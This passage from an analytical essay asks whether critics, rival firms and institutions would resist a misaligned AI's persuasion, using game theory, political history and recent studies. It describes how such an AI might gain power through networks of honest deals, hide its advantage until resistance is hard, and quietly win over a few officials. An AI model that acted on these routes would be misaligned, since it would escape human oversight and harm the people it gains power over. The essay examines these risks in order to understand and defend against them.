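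The Washington Post published its report on 30 October, four days before the election, when early voting was well under way, so it came too late for some voters. The investigation also shows that critics need not outspend such a source. A few reporters could find its mistakes by asking chatbots questions, and AI companies can stop using a site once they know about it. Nobody has measured whether the Ballot Brief changed any votes.

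Werdmuller asks whether newsrooms should respond by publishing open, checked information for chatbots to use. A newsroom that did so would bear the cost, but every other opponent of misleading sites would benefit too.

### Opponents who wait for each other

Game theorists study this problem with a model called the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose n opponents each lose v if nobody answers the AI, and any one of them can prevent the loss by paying a smaller cost, c. Each opponent would rather let another one pay. In the equilibrium where all of them behave alike, each stays silent with probability q, and replying is exactly as attractive as waiting:

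c = v × qⁿ⁻¹

The chance that nobody replies is qⁿ. In the table, the burden of replying is assumed to be a quarter of the loss that a reply prevents for each opponent.

| Number of opponents | Chance that a given opponent replies | Chance that nobody replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |

Adding opponents raises the chance that no one replies, but never above c ÷ v, which is 25% here. If replying takes little effort, free-riding alone will rarely leave the AI unanswered. In laboratory games, Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith (2017) found that people were less likely to volunteer in larger groups, as the theory predicts. Contrary to the theory, though, larger groups were also less likely to end up with no volunteer.

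Free-riding is a bigger problem when opponents have to keep paying. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser found that NATO members with larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence. The smaller members could rely on them. An alliance can therefore oppose a common enemy even if many members contribute little, as long as at least one has enough at stake to pay most of the cost.

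Political advertisers face similar incentives, because when three or more candidates are running, an attack on one also helps those who did not pay for it. In *Negative Advertising and Political Competition* (2016), Amit Gandhi, Daniela Iorio and Carly Urban found that among American primaries below the presidential level, two-candidate races were more than twice as likely to produce a negative advertisement as races with more candidates. A front-runner in a crowded field may therefore face less criticism than one would expect from the number of rivals.

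Opponents may also spend their effort on each other. In Germany's election of November 1932, the Social Democrats and Communists together won 37% of the vote, more than the Nazis' 33%. But the two left-wing parties were bitter enemies, and the Communists often treated the Social Democrats as the main threat.

Governments, newspapers and rival AI companies disagree about much else, but they could all oppose a misaligned AI. A rival company has an unusually strong reason to speak up, because it may win customers by showing that a competitor's AI is misaligned. However, a scandal could put people off AI in general, including the rival's.

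### Speed and volume

An AI can make claims faster than people can check them. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did. But a critic doesn't have to answer every message, because one refutation can serve everyone who heard the same false claim. Producing many messages therefore helps an AI most when it tells different people different things.

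Critics can also use AI. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested AI-written warnings against election rumours, both as articles and as chatbot conversations. In an earlier experiment with 4,293 American voters, they had found that AI-assisted warnings reduced belief in election rumours for at least a week. These warnings apply McGuire's idea of inoculation, so they work best when someone can predict the rumour. Claims that return at every election are easier to predict than something an AI has just invented.

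### Winning over a few people

Opponents have fewer chances to notice an AI that needs to persuade only a handful of officials or employees than one that needs to persuade a large audience.

*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that such an AI might not have to deceive anyone. The easiest way to persuade people is to find something that benefits both them and the persuader, then show them honest evidence that it does. Two people can make only so many useful deals with each other, but someone at the centre of a network can arrange trades among everyone else and keep part of the benefit, as a stock dealer profits from bringing buyers and sellers together.

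Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson's rise in the US Senate in the 1950s. The Democratic leader had little formal authority, and Johnson's two predecessors had lost their Senate seats. Johnson learned which senators needed campaign money, a vote on a bill or help with a local project. He treated all 203 committee seats as possible trades, and persuaded senators to swap so that more of them got seats they valued. Many disliked and distrusted him, but they owed him favours and wanted more.

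An AI could keep track of far more people and trades than a human could. Each successful deal would give it more information and access, which would help it find the next one. Binder therefore regards honest persuasion as a lower limit on what an AI could achieve, and expects that a sufficiently intelligent AI could go well beyond human ability through honest persuasion alone.

Critics would have no false claim to correct, and the people who benefited would have a reason to defend the AI, which they might do even if they disliked where the deals were leading. Suppose 100 people can each accept a deal worth £10 to them, but every accepted deal gives the AI power that eventually costs all 100 people £1 each. Accepting makes a person £9 better off whatever the others do, but if everyone accepts, each person gains £10 and loses £100. Someone who refuses gives up the £10 and does almost nothing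 to stop the others.

The small effects of election campaigns offer little reassurance here, because Johnson did not have to change his colleagues' political opinions. Binder thinks competition between AIs could help by forcing them to offer better terms, and that people might have their own AI to compare the offers. But a slightly better AI could use its gains to improve its position until no rival could keep up.

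Johnson's later career suggests another limit. When he became vice-president in 1961, his successor proposed that he continue to preside over meetings of the Democratic senators. The proposal passed, but seventeen senators voted against it, and Johnson gave it up. Much of his influence had depended on an office he no longer held. An AI's influence would likewise depend on the access and authority people gave it, and they could take these away if they noticed the danger in time.

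Present systems are probably far from Johnson's ability. Linch's best guess is that AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined, is between that of an ordinary person and that of a typical professional such as a salesperson or diplomat. Linch bases this less on experiments than on how little AI persuasion seems to have achieved in the world. The lack of visible effects is good evidence against successful mass persuasion, but weaker evidence against private influence over a few people, which would leave fewer traces.

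A small audience also includes fewer people who might raise the alarm. If each person the AI approaches has an independent 20% chance of reporting it, the attempt has an 80% chance of staying secret with one person, 33% with five and about 1% with twenty. Organizations can therefore protect themselves by requiring several people to approve important decisions. The protection is much weaker if those people all ask the same AI whether to approve.

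### Distrust and resistance after exposure

People may not learn to distrust a misleading AI from experience alone. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, an assistant that had been wrong on every earlier question was as persuasive as one that had always been right, unless people learned the correct answers. Users of a deceptive AI would often need a critic to tell them it had been wrong. Once they knew, they would probably be harder to persuade, as people were after DiGiuseppe and Robison warned them about ChatGPT's political bias.

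A visible advantage can also provoke rivals to act, as when candidates increase their advertising together, but they don't always do so. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth et al., 2007) examined eight international systems over more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency for weaker states to hold a rising power in check. A misaligned AI would also have reason to hide its advantage until resistance was difficult, which a candidate who needs millions of votes cannot do.

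In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect institutions to be an important source of stability as AI improves, although they think those institutions need serious reform. They think how quickly people and organizations change will limit AI's effects more than AI's abilities will. Giving AI the right goals is only one of the many kinds of defence they want against AI risks, and they call society's resilience the most neglected.

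Kapoor and colleagues make this case about AI in general, but it applies to persuasion too. An AI that wins over an official may still have to wait for a committee, a budget and perhaps a court, and the delay gives opponents time to object. They also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended tasks. Gaining influence inside an organization over many months is an open-ended task, so present systems may be worse at it than their success in short conversations suggests. But Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, so this gap may not protect people for long.

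Some institutional defences work even when nobody detects the persuasion. A rule that two people must approve a large payment can stop a dishonest one without anyone knowing that an AI suggested it. But such rules slow down honest payments too, and an organization that relies on AI to work faster will be tempted to relax them.
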